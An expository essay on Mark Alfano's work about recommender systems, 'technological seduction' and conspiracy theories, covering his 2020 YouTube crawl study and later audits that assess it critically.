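# Mark Alfano on recommender systems, virtue and technologically scaffolded cognition

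## How, on Alfano's account, can a recommender system shape what people believe?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a user next, using data about that user and others. YouTube, Netflix, Spotify and most social media sites use one. Mark Alfano, a professor of philosophy at Macquarie University in Sydney, has argued with several co-authors that such software can gradually lead people into beliefs they never set out to form. The account's central idea is that a recommendation can influence a person much as a seducer does. It draws more on moral philosophy and psychology than on computer science.

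Alfano received his doctorate from the City University of New York in 2011 and later held posts at Notre Dame, Princeton, Oregon, Delft and the Australian Catholic University. His Macquarie University profile lists his fields as social epistemology (how people learn things from and with one another), moral psychology and digital humanities. He has also written a book on Nietzsche.

### Character and circumstance

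Alfano wrote about character before he wrote about YouTube. An epistemic virtue is a disposition that helps a person to know and understand, such as curiosity, carefulness or intellectual humility. Virtue epistemologists explain knowledge in terms of such dispositions. Reliabilists count any quality that leads a person to the truth as a virtue, including good eyesight and memory, while responsibilists have character traits in mind. Alfano criticized the responsibilist theory first.

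Alfano drew on situationism, a view from social psychology. In a review of the essay collection *Epistemic Situationism*, Doris and Amaya (2018) describe it as the view that what people do and think depends less on their personal dispositions, and more on their circumstances, than one might expect. John Doris and Gilbert Harman had already used it against virtue ethics. In *Expanding the Situationist Challenge to Responsibilist Virtue Epistemology* (2012), Alfano set out three claims that cannot all be true: many people know quite a lot; knowledge is true belief acquired and kept through intellectual virtue; and most people lack the intellectual virtues. Anyone who accepts the third claim must either become a sceptic about ordinary knowledge or find another theory of knowledge.

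In *Epistemic Situationism* (2017), Alfano argues that virtues are rare because the traits people do have tend to be narrow. Someone may be open-minded only when in a good mood, or brave about contradicting a group only when at least one other person contradicts it too. He thinks such traits are too uninspiring to count as virtues. He claims only that there is too little evidence that enough people can attain good character, not that it is impossible. His claim also relies on social psychology, a field with well-known trouble reproducing its results, and the chapter ends with reflections on that trouble.

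In his first book, *Character as Moral Fiction* (2013), Alfano argues that there is reason to call people honest or open-minded, even though psychology suggests that most of them are not robustly so, because people tend to live up to what others say of them. Children become more studious when told they are hard-working, and adults become more generous when told they are generous. Alfano calls the result factitious virtue. On this view, virtue theorists should co-opt the situationist challenge instead of resisting it.

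Finn Janning, who reviewed the book in 2014, saw a danger in this. A young academic who is repeatedly called efficient and driven may live up to the description until he or she becomes depressed. The label affects behavior whether or not the ideal behind it is good, and someone else chose that ideal. Alfano and his co-authors later raised a similar worry about software.

### Scaffolds for thinking

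If belief depends this heavily on circumstances, we should study those circumstances, which for many people now include a feed of suggested videos. Technological scaffolding is technology outside the head that supports and shapes how a person thinks. Examples range from a simple shopping list to a powerful search engine. In *Digital Slot Machines*, Voinea, Marin and Vică (2024) treat social media platforms as scaffolds of attention and discuss hostile scaffolds, which work against the people who rely on them.

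YouTube is the case Alfano has studied most closely. A viewer who picks a video from the search results sees it beside a list of others, five or six of which fit on a laptop screen without scrolling. If the viewer does nothing, the top video on the list plays next. Alfano, Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues (2020), in *Technologically scaffolded atypical cognition*, trace the ranking to how YouTube makes money. The company sells advertisements, so it optimised the recommender mainly for watch-through, favouring videos that people are likely to watch to the end. According to YouTube, recommendations drove about 70% of watch time in 2018.

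In the 2020 paper, "atypical cognition" means thinking that departs from the norms of good belief formation. The opening example is the theory that shape-shifting alien reptiles control world events. The philosopher Neil Levy has argued that conspiracy theorising is not irrational from the inside. Alfano and his co-authors reply that it can seem reasonable to the person doing it but still often be irrational by an objective standard. They searched YouTube for paths from harmless topics to conspiracy theories, based on a theory from two years earlier.

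### Seduction in four steps

Alfano, Carter and Cheong (2018), in *Technological Seduction and Self-Radicalization*, begin with people who became extremists largely alone and online. One was Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015. According to prosecutors, Roof did not pick up his beliefs through personal contact with white supremacists. Others had already suggested that the internet might make shameful views look normal, or bring like-minded people together in isolation, where discussion pushes them all towards the extreme. Alfano and his co-authors deny that any one cause explains every case. They add that the way the web gathers and delivers information is also an influence, which they think others had overlooked.

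Alfano and his co-authors base their model of seduction partly on John Forrester's book on psychoanalysis, which summed up the first step as "I know what you're thinking." They add three more steps. The other person agrees that the seducer knows, the seducer proposes doing something, and the other person agrees to do it.

Most of the influence comes from the opening line. Whoever says it claims to know the listener's mind better than the listener does, and so claims an authority based on knowledge rather than force. The line also creates a kind of intimacy, since few things are more personal than one's thoughts. It sounds like a report of the listener's thoughts, but it may also produce them. People often find out what they think by hearing a thought put to them and accepting it, so someone who agrees that he was thinking something may have only just begun to think it. The authors cite *Character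 as Moral Fiction* here, and the mechanism is recognisably the one that produces factitious virtue, but without the good intentions.

Alfano, Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues cite some experimental support for this. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and others found that telling people what mental state they were in could change their preferences and voting intentions.

Seduction, unlike assault, needs the other person's consent. But it can interfere with the reasoning that should support that consent, a point the authors take from the philosopher Sarah Conly. It also tends to last. Someone who has been seduced would typically go on trusting the seducer and following their lead even if circumstances had been quite different. On the authors' account, information technology plays the functional role of the seducer, which doesn't require it to have a mind, and they take no position on whether machines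 can be agents.

### Menus and tags

Top-down seduction works through categories, menus and defaults that designers impose on all users alike. The first example is a drop-down menu. In August 2017, a visitor to The Daily Caller, an American political website, who moved the cursor over "The Issues" saw only defence, education and energy listed. A reader who picks from that list has already gone along with it, even though the page contained no claim that these were the only issues worth caring about. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls this habit of mind "what you see is all there is". A reader who started with a general wish to know about the issues could click on defence, then on the first story, and within seconds be reading about an army howitzer with "covfefe", a famous typing error of Donald Trump's, stamped on its gun.

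Tags can do the same for associations between ideas. Breitbart, a far-right American news site, filed stories under "Black Crime" but had no "White Crime" tag. Alfano and colleagues mapped which tags appeared together on stories published in 2016 by Breitbart, the public broadcaster NPR and the liberal Huffington Post. Mexican cartels, Muslim terrorists and gun confiscation are prominent in Breitbart's map. The other two maps include some of the same events, framed as less threatening, along with topics such as NASA's exploration of the solar system. Alfano and colleagues think a regular reader of Breitbart's Texas pages would plausibly come to associate Mexico with crime and both with badness.

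They compare these menus to Kant's categories, the concepts through which, for Kant, the mind must experience any object. They acknowledge that the comparison is only partial, because nobody can step outside Kant's categories, whereas a reader can always open another newspaper. But they claim that readers are likely not to, because people tend to stick with defaults.

The tag maps record what the sites published, not what readers went on to think, and the paper includes no survey of readers. Its claim that this process is highly likely to have affected some voters in the 2016 presidential election is therefore a conjecture, though not an unreasonable one.

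### Questions, answers and three letters

In bottom-up seduction, the system computes its suggestions from the user's own record (pages visited, searches, likes and shares, email, physical location) and the records of similar people. The seducer's opening line has some basis in fact, because the system has data on where similar people went next from the same point.

This troubles the authors because of their view of reasoning, which draws on work Alfano did with the philosopher Philipp Koralus. On this view, to reason is to ask a question, answer it, and go on to another. The process is path-dependent because what a person asks depends on which questions they asked earlier and which answers they accepted. An early diversion therefore changes the questions and answers that follow.

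Google can supply both the question and the answer in a round of reasoning, the first through autocomplete and the second through its ranked results. When the authors typed "why are women" into Google from the Netherlands, one of the suggested endings was "so mean", and most of the posts that came up for that query were strongly misogynistic in tone. Some claimed that feminism had corrupted women's natural impulses. A user who accepts the suggested question and then the top answer has contributed very little to that round, and the next one starts from the answer they accepted.

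The longest example in the paper concerns someone who wants to read about alternative energy. The user types "alt", and Google suggests "alt right", the name of a far-right movement. The user had not been interested in the movement but is now curious, and clicks the suggestion. Several of the top results are YouTube videos, and the user watches the first, an eleven-minute film by The Atlantic about Richard Spencer, a white nationalist. Autoplay then shows a clip of Spencer talking to Al Jazeera, followed by a "best of" compilation of Spencer facing a hostile audience at Texas A&M University. The compilation is propaganda, posted by a white supremacist account called Demography is Destiny to celebrate Spencer's politics.

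It's easy to read too much into this vivid example. The searches were real, but the user is imaginary, and the first two videos come from established news organisations. The user also makes a choice when "alt right" looks more interesting than energy. Alfano, Carter and Cheong concede that the process may not bypass human cognition entirely, but they say it can bypass critical reasoning. The bigger gap is that the example ends with a person watching a video. They assert, but the example doesn't show, that such a viewer might then accept the attribution, meet a call to action and act on it. They add that some participants in the 2017 "Unite the Right" rally in Charlottesville seem to have followed exactly these steps.

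The 2020 paper proposes a mechanism by which watching something could lead people to believe it. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people tend to like things merely because they have met them before. Later experiments found that people also tend to think they know what they have already encountered. This is a serviceable rule of thumb in a decent environment, but it can go badly wrong where falsehoods are common. A system that keeps serving more of what a person already finds engaging will amplify the effect. Levy argues that fake news is liable to fool even wary people, so caution may not help much.

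### Attractors

A single round of question and answer rarely has much effect on anyone, so the theory depends on repetition. Alfano and his co-authors describe this repetition using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems whose states affect how they change. Such a system has state variables, *x*, and a law, *L*, usually a set of differential equations, that governs how *x* changes over time. An attractor is a set of states towards which the system moves from all nearby states, and its basin of attraction is the surrounding region from which this happens. For example, a star's gravity pulls a drifting object slightly closer, where the pull is stronger. A repeller does the opposite, pushing the object further away each time.

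On Alfano's account, every news story someone reads within one site's categories shapes which sources they trust, making them less receptive to whatever might have drawn them away. Search and autoplay create another loop, in which each click adds to the record used to generate the next suggestion.

Attractors are neutral in themselves. As an example of a good one, Alfano and his co-authors describe a couple remembering something together, each prompting the other until they arrive at a memory that neither would have recovered alone. The feedback has the same structure as in a harmful attractor but leads to a better result. Alfano and his co-authors therefore reject any remedy that would simply abolish attractors.

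Alfano and his co-authors use "attractor" more as an analogy than as a model. They don't specify what the state variables would be for a person reading the news, and they give no law for how those variables change. They come closest to a measurement when they suggest that attractors might show up as items with very many links pointing in and few pointing out.

Even a careful reader would find it hard to avoid the bad ones. Giving up online news leaves a person uninformed. Choosing several good outlets helps only if they are independent, which is hard to establish. Going straight to a search engine avoids the editors' menus but exposes readers to suggestions based on their own history. People whose online habits are not naturally virtuous, which on this account means almost everyone, would need a great deal of luck to avoid every such trap. This is the same argument situationists made earlier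 about the influence of moods, now applied to websites.

### What is new about this?

Alfano and colleagues accept that top-down seduction is a kind of nudging, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for arranging people's options so as to steer them while leaving them free to choose. Some steering is unavoidable, since a supermarket has to put something near the checkout. Some serves the person who arranged the options. The New York Times, for example, left subscribers free to cancel, but only by telephone and during business hours. Top-down seduction doesn't require a computer, since a small town with one Protestant school and one Catholic school has a version of it.

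Alfano and his co-authors find two differences between online and offline seduction. The first is personalised feedback. They see no obvious offline counterpart to bottom-up seduction, and they think its interplay with top-down seduction creates a special trap, because a reader who escapes a site's menus may land in a loop of personal suggestions. The second is friction, the small effort it takes to continue. Push notifications, pop-ups and autoplay remove nearly all of it by design. They grant that this second difference is one of degree.

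Personalised feedback is the better answer, though perhaps not quite as good as Alfano's account suggests. A bookseller also remembers what regular customers bought and suggests what similar customers liked. But the bookseller knows about little except books, sees the customer once a month, and does not start the next book automatically, as a recommender system can start the next item.

Recommender systems differ from ordinary persuasion, in which the listener can examine the persuader's reasons as someone else's. A suggestion presented as the user's own probable next thought is much harder to challenge.

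### Who is to blame?

Alfano, Carter and Cheong worry that the present internet reliably fosters attitudes which other ways of spreading information would not. This puts them on the side of Langdon Winner, who argued in 1986 that artefacts can have politics. Winner described two ways this happens. Adopting a technology may require certain relations between people and rule out others, so that building it settles a political question more or less for good. Or the technology may merely fit one set of political relations well and another badly. Alfano, Carter and Cheong contrast Winner's view with that of Omotoyinbo, who, writing in 2014 about online radicalisation, called the internet user the criminal and the net "a guiltless accomplice".

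Winner's best-known example was a set of parkway bridges by the planner Robert Moses. Heyndels (2023) notes in *Technology and Neutrality* that historians have disputed its accuracy, and adds that a counterexample to the neutrality of technology need not have actually occurred. In *Designed to Seduce*, Tollon (2021) argues against the thesis that technology is value-neutral, a mere means to whatever ends its users bring, and looks for a counterexample in Alfano's research. The argument relies on affordances, a term from ecological psychology for the actions that a thing invites. YouTube's recommender makes some actions more likely than others, and Tollon argues that it can thereby influence what its users come to value.

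A third position, set out in Cardiff University's *Extended confirmation bias*, attributes the bias to the system that user and algorithm form together, rather than dividing the blame between them. In a hypothetical example, a man called Nigel trains YouTube's algorithm with his clicks, and the algorithm's selections then reinforce his views.

That may be the right description of the loop, but it leaves open who should have done something about it. In their 2018 theory, Alfano, Carter and Cheong hold that bottom-up seduction can occur without anyone's agency except that of the person who falls for it, which on its own would seem to support Omotoyinbo. Yet somebody at YouTube decided that the recommender should optimise for watch-through and that autoplay should be on by default, even if nobody there wanted to radicalise anyone. Alfano, Carter and Cheong distinguish negligent design from reckless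 and malicious design, and their theory best supports a charge of negligence for decisions like these.

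## What did the 2020 YouTube study do, and what did it find?

Whether YouTube's designers were negligent depends partly on what their software was recommending. Over five weeks in August and September 2019, Alfano and colleagues used a program to follow the site's recommendations. Members of the team then watched the videos that came up most often. YouTube adjusts the recommender constantly, so the results describe only those weeks.

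The researchers had in mind Buckey Wolfe, who killed his brother with a sword in January 2019, apparently because he thought his brother was a lizard. Over the previous several years, Wolfe's YouTube "likes" had moved from music and martial arts to far-right politics and conspiracy theories. The researchers don't treat Wolfe as a typical viewer. They suspect that people who are already psychologically vulnerable are the most susceptible, and they accept that such people might become radicalised even without YouTube.

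### Thirty searches

The team drew four starting topics from Wolfe's history: martial arts, fitness, firearms and "gurus" such as Jordan Peterson and Ben Shapiro. Because all four are stereotypically masculine and right-wing, the team added natural foods and tiny houses, which people associate more with anti-capitalism and worry about the environment.

The team had some reason to expect the topics to differ. In *Pathways to conspiracy*, Klein, Clutton and Dunn (2019) had studied people who went on to post in Reddit's main conspiracy forum. In Reddit's political forums, these people outnumbered members of a control group by 2.4 to 1, the largest gap for any theme. For YouTube, the team registered a prediction in advance that gurus and firearms would lead to the most conspiracy theories, in equal measure, followed by natural foods, martial arts, fitness and tiny houses. They based this prediction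 on discussion among themselves and a few unsystematic searches.

Each topic had five search terms, which makes thirty starting searches. (A later passage in the paper says sixty, but only thirty fits the other figures.) The crawler, a program that follows links automatically, was a modified version of one by Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer. It entered a search term and took the first *k* results. It then collected the top *b* recommendations for each of those videos, then the top *b* for each of the new ones, and so on down to level *h*. If no video ever came up twice, the number collected would be

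*S* = Σ *kb*ⁱ⁻¹, summed over the levels *i* = 1 to *h*.

The team set *k*, *b* and *h* all to 5. The search results count as the first level, so "five levels" means one set of search results and four rounds of recommendations. One search term then gives 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 results, five terms give 19,525 per topic, and six topics give 117,150. Many of these were repeats, because different videos often led to the same recommendation. The total counts only one crawl per term, although the team launched five.

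The crawler used a new account with no history. A virtual private network, which disguises a computer's location, made it appear to be in St. Louis, Missouri. YouTube could therefore personalise its suggestions only by location and by the searches. Alfano and colleagues call this a significant limitation, since almost everyone who comes to YouTube has already given Google years of searches, emails and map requests. They defend it as a way of imitating a perfectly naive and passive viewer.

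Even so, the crawl left out bottom-up seduction, the main mechanism of the theory behind it. A real user's viewing history might have made the recommendations worse, or it might have kept someone who likes cooking on cooking videos. Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review*, found the same gap in most research on YouTube's recommender, with only four of 23 studies taking personalisation into account.

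The 117,150 videos, some of them three hours long, were too many to watch, so the team chose 100 per topic using PageRank, a method first devised for ranking web pages. A video's PageRank is the probability that a viewer who clicks recommendations at random will land on it. This is high when many videos lead to it, especially videos that many others lead to in turn. The team treats high-scoring videos as basins of attraction, which provides a numerical measure for the attractors in the 2018 theory. However, real viewers don't click at random, and autoplay always picks the top recommendation.

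### Grading the videos

Alfano, Carter and Clutton each graded all 600 videos independently. They gave a video a 1 if it had no conspiratorial content. They gave it a 2, for a mild conspiracy theory, if it contained a claim that powerful forces influence its topic or try to. A 3, for a severe conspiracy theory, required the further claim that those forces systematically distort the evidence about their actions or existence. Videos that were no longer available when the coders looked got an x.

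The further claim matters because it can make a theory impossible to refute. Believers count evidence that fits the theory in its favour and see evidence against it as planted by the conspirators. According to Alfano and colleagues, a believer may be in a good position if the theory is true but may be unable to get back to the truth if it is false, and cannot tell from their own point of view which situation they are in.

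"No way back" now looks too strong, since people who believe conspiracy theories can apparently move away from them with help. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) describes earlier work in which a conversation with an AI system, using evidence tailored to the person, substantially and durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, report a reduction for theories about health. A recommender that keeps suggesting similar conspiracy content is unlikely to provide such help.

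The coders agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss's kappa of .445, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When two coders agreed, their grade stood. All three disagreed on 14 videos (2.3%), and a member of the team settled those after a second viewing. A bigger worry is that the coders were also co-authors who had registered a prediction that their grades would test, and a coder watching Jordan Peterson could hardly avoid knowing which topic the video came from.

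### Is it irrational to believe in conspiracies?

Several philosophers would object to the assumption that it is bad for recommendations to lead people to conspiracy theories. Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited*, notes that history is full of conspiracies. The reign of Elizabeth I alone had the Ridolfi, Throckmorton and Babington plots. Karl Popper attacked the "conspiracy theory of society", on which conspirators bring about everything that happens. Pigden replies that no sane person believes this, and that its falsehood gives no reason to doubt any particular conspiracy theory. He concludes that it is itself a superstition to think that suspecting conspiracies is superstitious.

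Particularism is the view that we should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, allows that some theories have features that justify suspicion, such as surviving for years without any new evidence in their favour. But this suspicion is weak until somebody investigates. For a time, many journalists probably thought the Watergate story was a poorly evidenced conspiracy theory. Dentith thinks someone should investigate even the theory about lizard people.

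The team replies that their scale doesn't depend on conspiracy theories being false or their believers being irrational. They accept that powerful groups sometimes do influence important matters and hide what they did. The scale picks out claims that are dangerous to believe, whether or not they are true.

That answers the objection, but it means that a sober and accurate documentary about Watergate would get a 3, so the grades don't measure how much falsehood or bad reasoning YouTube was recommending. Noordhof (2025), in *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*, comes closer to identifying the fault. Suppose a theory, together with some background assumptions, implies that something happened, but it didn't. A believer can save the theory by changing an assumption. Scientists legitimately do this too, but they then look for new predictions to test the revised version. Similarly,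 someone who says that the conspirators hid the evidence ought to look for traces of the hiding. Noordhof objects to people who always explain the evidence away and never look. On this view, the fault lies in how a theory's defenders treat evidence, which a coder can't reliably judge from one claim in one video.

In *What should educators do about bad beliefs?*, Neil Levy (2026) argues that people form most of their beliefs by trusting what others tell them, that this is rational, and that false beliefs mostly come from people doing their best in a polluted information environment. This supports Alfano's case, because if viewers reason well enough but their surroundings mislead them, whoever arranges those surroundings bears more responsibility.

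Levy also doubts that many people believe the stranger theories. In one survey, 4% of Americans said that shape-shifting reptiles control the world. Levy and colleagues asked 1,044 Australians about six conspiracy theories from existing research or politics, and a seventh that the researchers added, in which the Canadian military is breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. People who endorsed the raccoon theory endorsed an average of 4.08 of the other six, compared with 0.50 for everyone else. More than half of those who endorsed the raccoon theory also said both that the coronavirus is a myth and that 5G networks spread it. Levy thinks most of these answers are insincere. If people say such things for fun, they may well watch videos about them for fun too.

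### The results

The table shows the share of conspiratorial videos (those graded 2 or 3) among those still available to grade, and the average length of the top 100 videos for each topic.

| Topic | Predicted rank | Actual rank | Conspiratorial share | Average length (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gurus | 1= | 1 | .475 | 57 |
| Natural foods | 3 | 2 | .115 | 21 |
| Firearms | 1= | 3 | .096 | 20 |
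| Fitness | 5 | 4 | .072 | 23 |
| Martial arts | 4 | 5 | .034 | 15 |
| Tiny houses | 6 | 6 | .030 | 27 |

The team found conspiracy theories among the most-recommended videos for all six topics. They describe their prediction as "largely borne out", since the top and bottom topics were right and two neighbouring pairs had only swapped places. This is generous, because they had predicted that firearms would equal gurus, and the firearms share was about a fifth of the guru share. The order lower down the table doesn't mean much either, because with at most 100 videos per topic, the shares for martial arts and tiny houses each represent three videos at most.

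The guru figure stands out and probably reflects a real difference, but there are reasons to discount it somewhat. A 2 is easy to get, and even a lecture on Alfano's own theory, which claims that a powerful company shapes what people believe, might well get one. The guru videos tended to be political, and claims about powerful forces are common in political talk. They also averaged nearly an hour, which leaves plenty of time for at least one such claim. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because tiny-house videos were the second longest and had the lowest share.

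The table could instead understate the problem, if the missing videos were more conspiratorial than the rest. Videos disappear for many reasons, but the team says the most common is that someone has flagged the video for breaking YouTube's rules.

The paper's central claim is that a path leads from seemingly harmless topics to conspiracy theories. Tiny houses and martial arts are harmless topics, but only about 3% of their top videos were conspiratorial. Gurus led to far more, but someone who searches for a guru such as Ben Shapiro is already looking for political argument. Natural foods may be the best example of a path, even though its share of conspiratorial videos was much lower than that of gurus. Its most-recommended videos included the documentary *The Revelation of the Pyramids* and a video about interstellar travel, neither of which has much to do with food. When the team ran a statistical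 analysis of the words in 480 available transcripts, natural foods stood out for a cluster of terms such as "universe", "ancient" and "energy".

Alfano and colleagues expect even minor effects to add up because YouTube is so large. They cite its figures of two billion users a month and over a billion hours of viewing a day.

### Was there a rabbit hole?

Critics of YouTube worry that its suggestions escalate, for example from a video about jogging to videos about running, then marathons, then ultramarathons. To look for this, the team checked the level at which each of the 600 videos first appeared.

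Severe conspiracy theories came from several topics at the first level, but from a single topic at every deeper level. Mild ones came from several topics down to the third level. The fifth level was almost entirely guru videos, and the team concludes that the "rabbit hole" effect is especially pronounced for gurus.

The data don't show that the recommended videos became more extreme at deeper levels. Guru videos dominated the deepest level under every grade, including the grade for videos with no conspiratorial content, which shows only that the crawler kept finding new and popular videos for longer on this topic than on others. Because nearly half of the guru videos were conspiratorial, a count across all six topics would show more conspiracy theories at the deepest level even if no individual viewer's recommendations got worse. To show escalation, the team would need to find that the conspiratorial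 share rises from level to level within one topic, and they don't report a test of this.

The severe videos fit the idea even less well. If the charts number the levels as the formula does, the first level is the search results, so outside that topic the crawler reached the severe videos before it had followed any recommendations. The recommender did lead back to them, or they would not have reached the top 100, but a viewer could have found them in the first five results of a search.

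### How possibly, and how actually

The study also has no baseline. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that they showed that YouTube's recommender promotes conspiracy theories, but not that it promotes them more than an alternative would. They had no access to an older version of the recommender and could not say what a neutral one would look like. They are less careful elsewhere, writing that their research supports the claim that a change to the algorithm had shifted YouTube towards longer and more conspiratorial videos. The study can't show such a change because it examined the recommender at only one point in time.

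The study also involved no viewers. People tend to leave when they dislike what they see, but the crawler did not. The researchers also didn't measure anyone's beliefs before or after watching. They themselves raise a rival explanation, that people already inclined towards conspiracy theories may use YouTube to fill in the details. Their results fit that explanation just as well.

Alfano and his colleagues claim to offer a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could come about, without evidence that it does or how often. This is useful because it shows that following YouTube's suggestions can lead from natural foods to conspiracy theories, which a sceptic could previously have denied. The use of PageRank also makes the result more than a bare possibility, since the conspiratorial videos were among those the recommendations led to most often.

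A how-actually explanation would need real people. The team suggests randomly assigning users, or at least simulated users, to different topics and measuring how far they come to accept the relevant conspiracy theories. They add that this would be hard to do ethically because, if the worry is justified, some participants would leave the experiment with false beliefs.

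## Has later evidence borne out the worry about YouTube?

Researchers have since run something close to that experiment, along with several large audits of YouTube's recommendations. Their findings can look contradictory, partly because people often treat three claims as one: that YouTube recommends conspiracy theories, that it amplifies them, so that people watch more of them than they would have chosen to, and that watching them persuades people. The first claim could be true and the other two false if YouTube recommended conspiracy videos only to people who were already looking for them, and those people watched for years without changing their minds.

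Most of the later evidence also comes from after YouTube changed its recommendations. In January 2019, the company announced that it would cut recommendations of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and of videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those claiming that the earth is flat. The date of each study therefore affects how it bears on the original worry.

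### Before and after the change

*A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) covered both periods. Alfano's team had adapted Chaslot's crawler. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, the researchers took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 popular news and information channels and collected YouTube's first 20 suggestions for what to watch next. They then used a classifier to estimate how likely each video was to be conspiratorial, based on its title, description, transcript and comments. In a test against human judgement, 78% of the videos the classifier flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of all the conspiratorial videos.

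At the end of 2018, almost 10% of the recommendations were conspiratorial. The share fell from April 2019 to a low of 3% at the start of June. YouTube said that month that its changes had cut the time people spent watching borderline videos through recommendations by more than half, and in December it put the reduction at 70%. Faddoul and colleagues found these statements mostly consistent with their own data. But when they gave more weight to suggestions shown beside popular videos, they found that the share had risen again since May 2019. By early 2020 it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the changes.

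The cuts were also uneven. Over 20% of conspiratorial recommendations had gone to ten channels, including that of David Icke, who popularised the theory about lizard people. Their share fell below 0.5%, while that of five others, among them Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from under 0.5% to 25%. The researchers found no conspiratorial recommendations about the coronavirus, though YouTube hosted many such videos. They concluded that YouTube could demote the content it chose to.

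This is good evidence that YouTube recommended conspiracy theories on a large scale, at least to viewers without a watch history. It also partly supplies the baseline that the 2020 study lacked. Unless people stopped making conspiracy videos in the spring of 2019, the older recommender promoted more of them than its successor did. Alfano's team ran its crawl that August and September, after the steepest fall, and might well have found more of these videos a year earlier.

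### Is watch-through still the goal?

Alfano and colleagues cited a 2015 news article for their claim that YouTube optimised mainly for watch-through, so their evidence was already several years old. YouTube now gives its recommender two goals: to help viewers find videos they want to watch, and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. The recommender still uses how long people watch and how much of each video they watch, along with likes, "not interested" clicks and survey answers. According to YouTube, the surveys help the system understand "satisfaction, not just watch time". The company lists these signals without giving their weights.

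"Mainly optimised for watch-through" is therefore not a safe description of YouTube today. But the new goal may make less difference than it seems to. Someone who enjoys a video about lizard people will presumably say so in a survey, and a system that maximises satisfaction would then suggest another. YouTube says it also considers a channel's reputation and quality, and uses outside evaluators to judge how an average viewer might perceive the content. These checks are a more relevant safeguard than the new goal.

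### Viewers with a history

Neither Alfano's crawler nor Faddoul's had a viewing history. In the first week of May 2021, Schellingerhout, Beraldo and Marx (2023), in *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms*, created 20 Google accounts and had a logged-in bot watch 15 videos on each. As a baseline, five bots watched random videos without conspiracy theories. Another five watched random conspiracy videos. The remaining ten started with conspiracy videos, then chose whichever of YouTube's suggestions was most likely to be another. Five of them chose from the list beside the current video, and the other five from the homepage. After every video, the researchers classified the top 20 suggestions on each bot's homepage.

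Bots that watched random conspiracy videos received 3.8 times as many conspiratorial suggestions as the baseline bots, compared with 4.8 times as many for bots that chose from the list beside the video and 6.3 times as many for bots that chose from the homepage. The difference from the baseline stabilized after about four to six videos, and roughly half of the homepage group's suggestions were eventually conspiratorial. When the researchers then had the same bots watch 15 ordinary videos, the share of conspiratorial suggestions fell only slowly and mostly stayed above the baseline.

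With five bots per group, the ranking of the strategies is uncertain. Among the three conspiracy-watching groups, only the gap between the homepage group and the random group was statistically significant. The accounts were also brand new and had shown no other interests, which would make any recommender respond too strongly to what they watched. Still, the contrast with the baseline is too large to dismiss, and it supports the personal feedback loop in Alfano's theory, which the 2020 crawl left out. *A Survey of Information Disorder on Video-Sharing Platforms* (2025) similarly reports, based on several audits, that watch history drives these bubbles, while personal attributes have limited influence.

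The results for the baseline bots are just as important for Alfano's claim. There was no upward trend in conspiracy videos for these bots. Watching a random mixture of videos isn't the same as regularly watching videos about natural foods, but the result doesn't support the idea that harmless viewing tends to lead to conspiracy theories. The experiment mostly shows what happens to someone who already watches conspiracy videos.

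In Alfano's theory, the loop also draws on what people do outside YouTube. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) report a first test of this with 100 logged-out bots, some of which visited news articles that fact-checkers had labelled as misinformation. When the browser allowed Google to track the bots, YouTube's suggestions became more similar to known false claims, by 0.0134 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers saw no such increase when the browser blocked tracking. The effect is tiny, and a video debunking a false claim would also register as similar to that claim.

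### Does YouTube amplify what people want?

For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023), 1,181 Americans let a browser extension record what they watched on YouTube and what it recommended to them between July and December 2020. The researchers studied "extremist" channels and a milder category, "alternative" channels. Only 6.1% of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. Viewing of both kinds rose steeply with hostile sexism, which many participants had reported in a survey two years earlier. Subscribers to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7% of the views of extremist videos. Nearly half of those views came from other sites.

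Chen and colleagues counted a "rabbit hole" each time someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel without subscribing to any channel of that kind. They found this in 0.01% of video visits, among 3% of participants.

Three per cent of American adults is more than seven million people, though most of them may have watched only one video. The study also didn't cover viewing on phones, and its authors treat their count as a lower bound. They add that people who were subscribers in 2020 might have first found those channels through YouTube's suggestions before 2019. The study therefore shows who was watching extremist channels in 2020 but not how they started. It also sorted videos by channel, so a film about aliens building the pyramids might not have counted as either kind.

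Chen's team could see what people clicked, but not what they would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to estimate this. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, recorded in 2021 and 2022, and deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right channels. In early 2023, they had four logged-in bots watch the same 60 videos from one person's history. One bot went on to watch the next 60 videos that the person had actually watched. The other three followed the recommender, by taking the top suggestion beside each video, a random one from the same list, or a random one from the homepage. The researchers then calculated

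preference = partisanship of the person's own videos − partisanship of the recommended videos.

A positive number means that the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied. The number was positive for all three ways of following recommendations. It was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers and small for centrists. It didn't change over the 60 steps, which is evidence against steady escalation.

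People can be partisan without being interested in conspiracy theories. But Hosseinmardi and colleagues got similar results when they scored channels by how strongly their owners presented themselves as anti-establishment, which is closer to Alfano's concern. Though limited, this is the best evidence that YouTube was not amplifying such content on average in 2023.

However, the real people in the comparison chose their videos while YouTube was making suggestions to them, so what the researchers call preference may partly result from earlier recommendations. If Alfano is right about seduction, we should expect this, because a person who has accepted enough suggestions comes to want more of the same.

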